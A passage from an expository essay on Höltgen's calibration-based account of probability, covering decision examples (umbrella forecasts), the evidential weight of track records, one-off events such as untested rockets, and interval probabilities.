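The set is finite and can contain events of any kind. If all the predictions in the set are equal, each must equal the relative frequency, which is how finite frequentists define probability. Höltgen uses the equation to test predictions, not to define probability.

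The equation alone is a weak test because errors can cancel. Someone who is certain of rain on a dry day and of dry weather on a wet day passes it. Höltgen therefore requires calibration on every group of events that have the same value to the person using the predictions.

Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes you 1 unit of annoyance, and getting wet without one causes 3. If the probability of rain is $p$, carrying it causes $1-p$ units on average and leaving it at home causes $3p$, so carrying it is better when $p$ is above 0.25. If you follow Anna's forecasts, you will carry it every day, for a total of 70 units over the 100 days. If you follow Ben's, you will carry it on 40 days, 16 of them dry, and get wet on 6 of the other 60, for a total of $16 + 18 = 34$. Because the forecasts were calibrated, you could have worked out both totals from them in advance.

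Höltgen proves in general that if predictions are calibrated on the relevant groups, the policy with the highest expected value also gives the highest actual total. The proof does not require true probabilities, so it holds even in a deterministic world. But the predictions would have to be perfect to compare every possible combination of decisions, and not only rules such as "carry an umbrella if the chance of rain is above 25 per cent".

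We have to assume that a method will be well calibrated in future, but a good record supports the assumption. Suppose a method's predictions are too high by 0.2 on average across a large population of cases. At most about 0.4 per cent of all possible samples of 500 cases would show an average error below 0.05. A good record on 500 cases is therefore unlikely to be misleading about future cases, as long as those cases resemble a fair sample from the same population, which no calculation can guarantee.

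Höltgen's account fits one-off events better than either version of frequentism. A detailed weather simulation may never receive the same measurements twice, so no trial repeats, but its forecasts can still be calibrated. Höltgen also thinks that Angelina Jolie was right to take 87 per cent as her own risk, as long as she understood it as the result of one method and not as a fact doctors had discovered about her body.

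Höltgen's account is weakest on the choice of method. Anna's and Ben's methods are both calibrated, and Höltgen holds that neither gives the true probability, because there isn't one, and that the better method is the one that serves the user's purposes. That is sensible advice about rain, but many physicists would resist it for radium. No attempt to predict individual decays has improved on the half-life of 1,600 years, and it is hard to believe that this reflects only the methods people have chosen. Höltgen replies that a probability can look objective because new information doesn't change it, but that this doesn't make it objective. He adds that some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic.

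### An event unlike any other

Before a new kind of rocket first flies, engineers have no launch record for that design, but they can test the valves and engines separately and combine the results to estimate the probability of failure. That estimate depends on the assumption that the parts will fail independently, or in some known pattern, and the launch is the first test of that assumption.

A well-tested theory can also support a probability for an event that happens only once. If quantum physics implied a probability that the universe would be closed, the success of the theory's other predictions would be evidence for that number, even though physicists could not check it by counting universes. A person who trusts the theory would have a good reason to adopt the number as a degree of belief.

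Without such a theory, the forecaster's record on other questions is the main evidence. Höltgen thinks that good past calibration gives some reason to trust a single forecast, and that a higher forecast probability then gives more reason to expect the event. But the reason may be weak, since a record on elections and football matches may be little evidence of how well the forecaster can predict an unprecedented war. Höltgen considers calibration too strong an assumption for a few very serious decisions.

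One response is to state a range of probabilities. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 55 to 80 per cent chance of winning is claiming less than one who says 70. If a bet pays 1 when the candidate wins, a cautious person can use the range by buying the bet only for less than 0.55, selling it only for more than 0.80, and not betting at prices in between. A patient deciding on an operation cannot abstain in this way, because refusing the operation also carries a risk.
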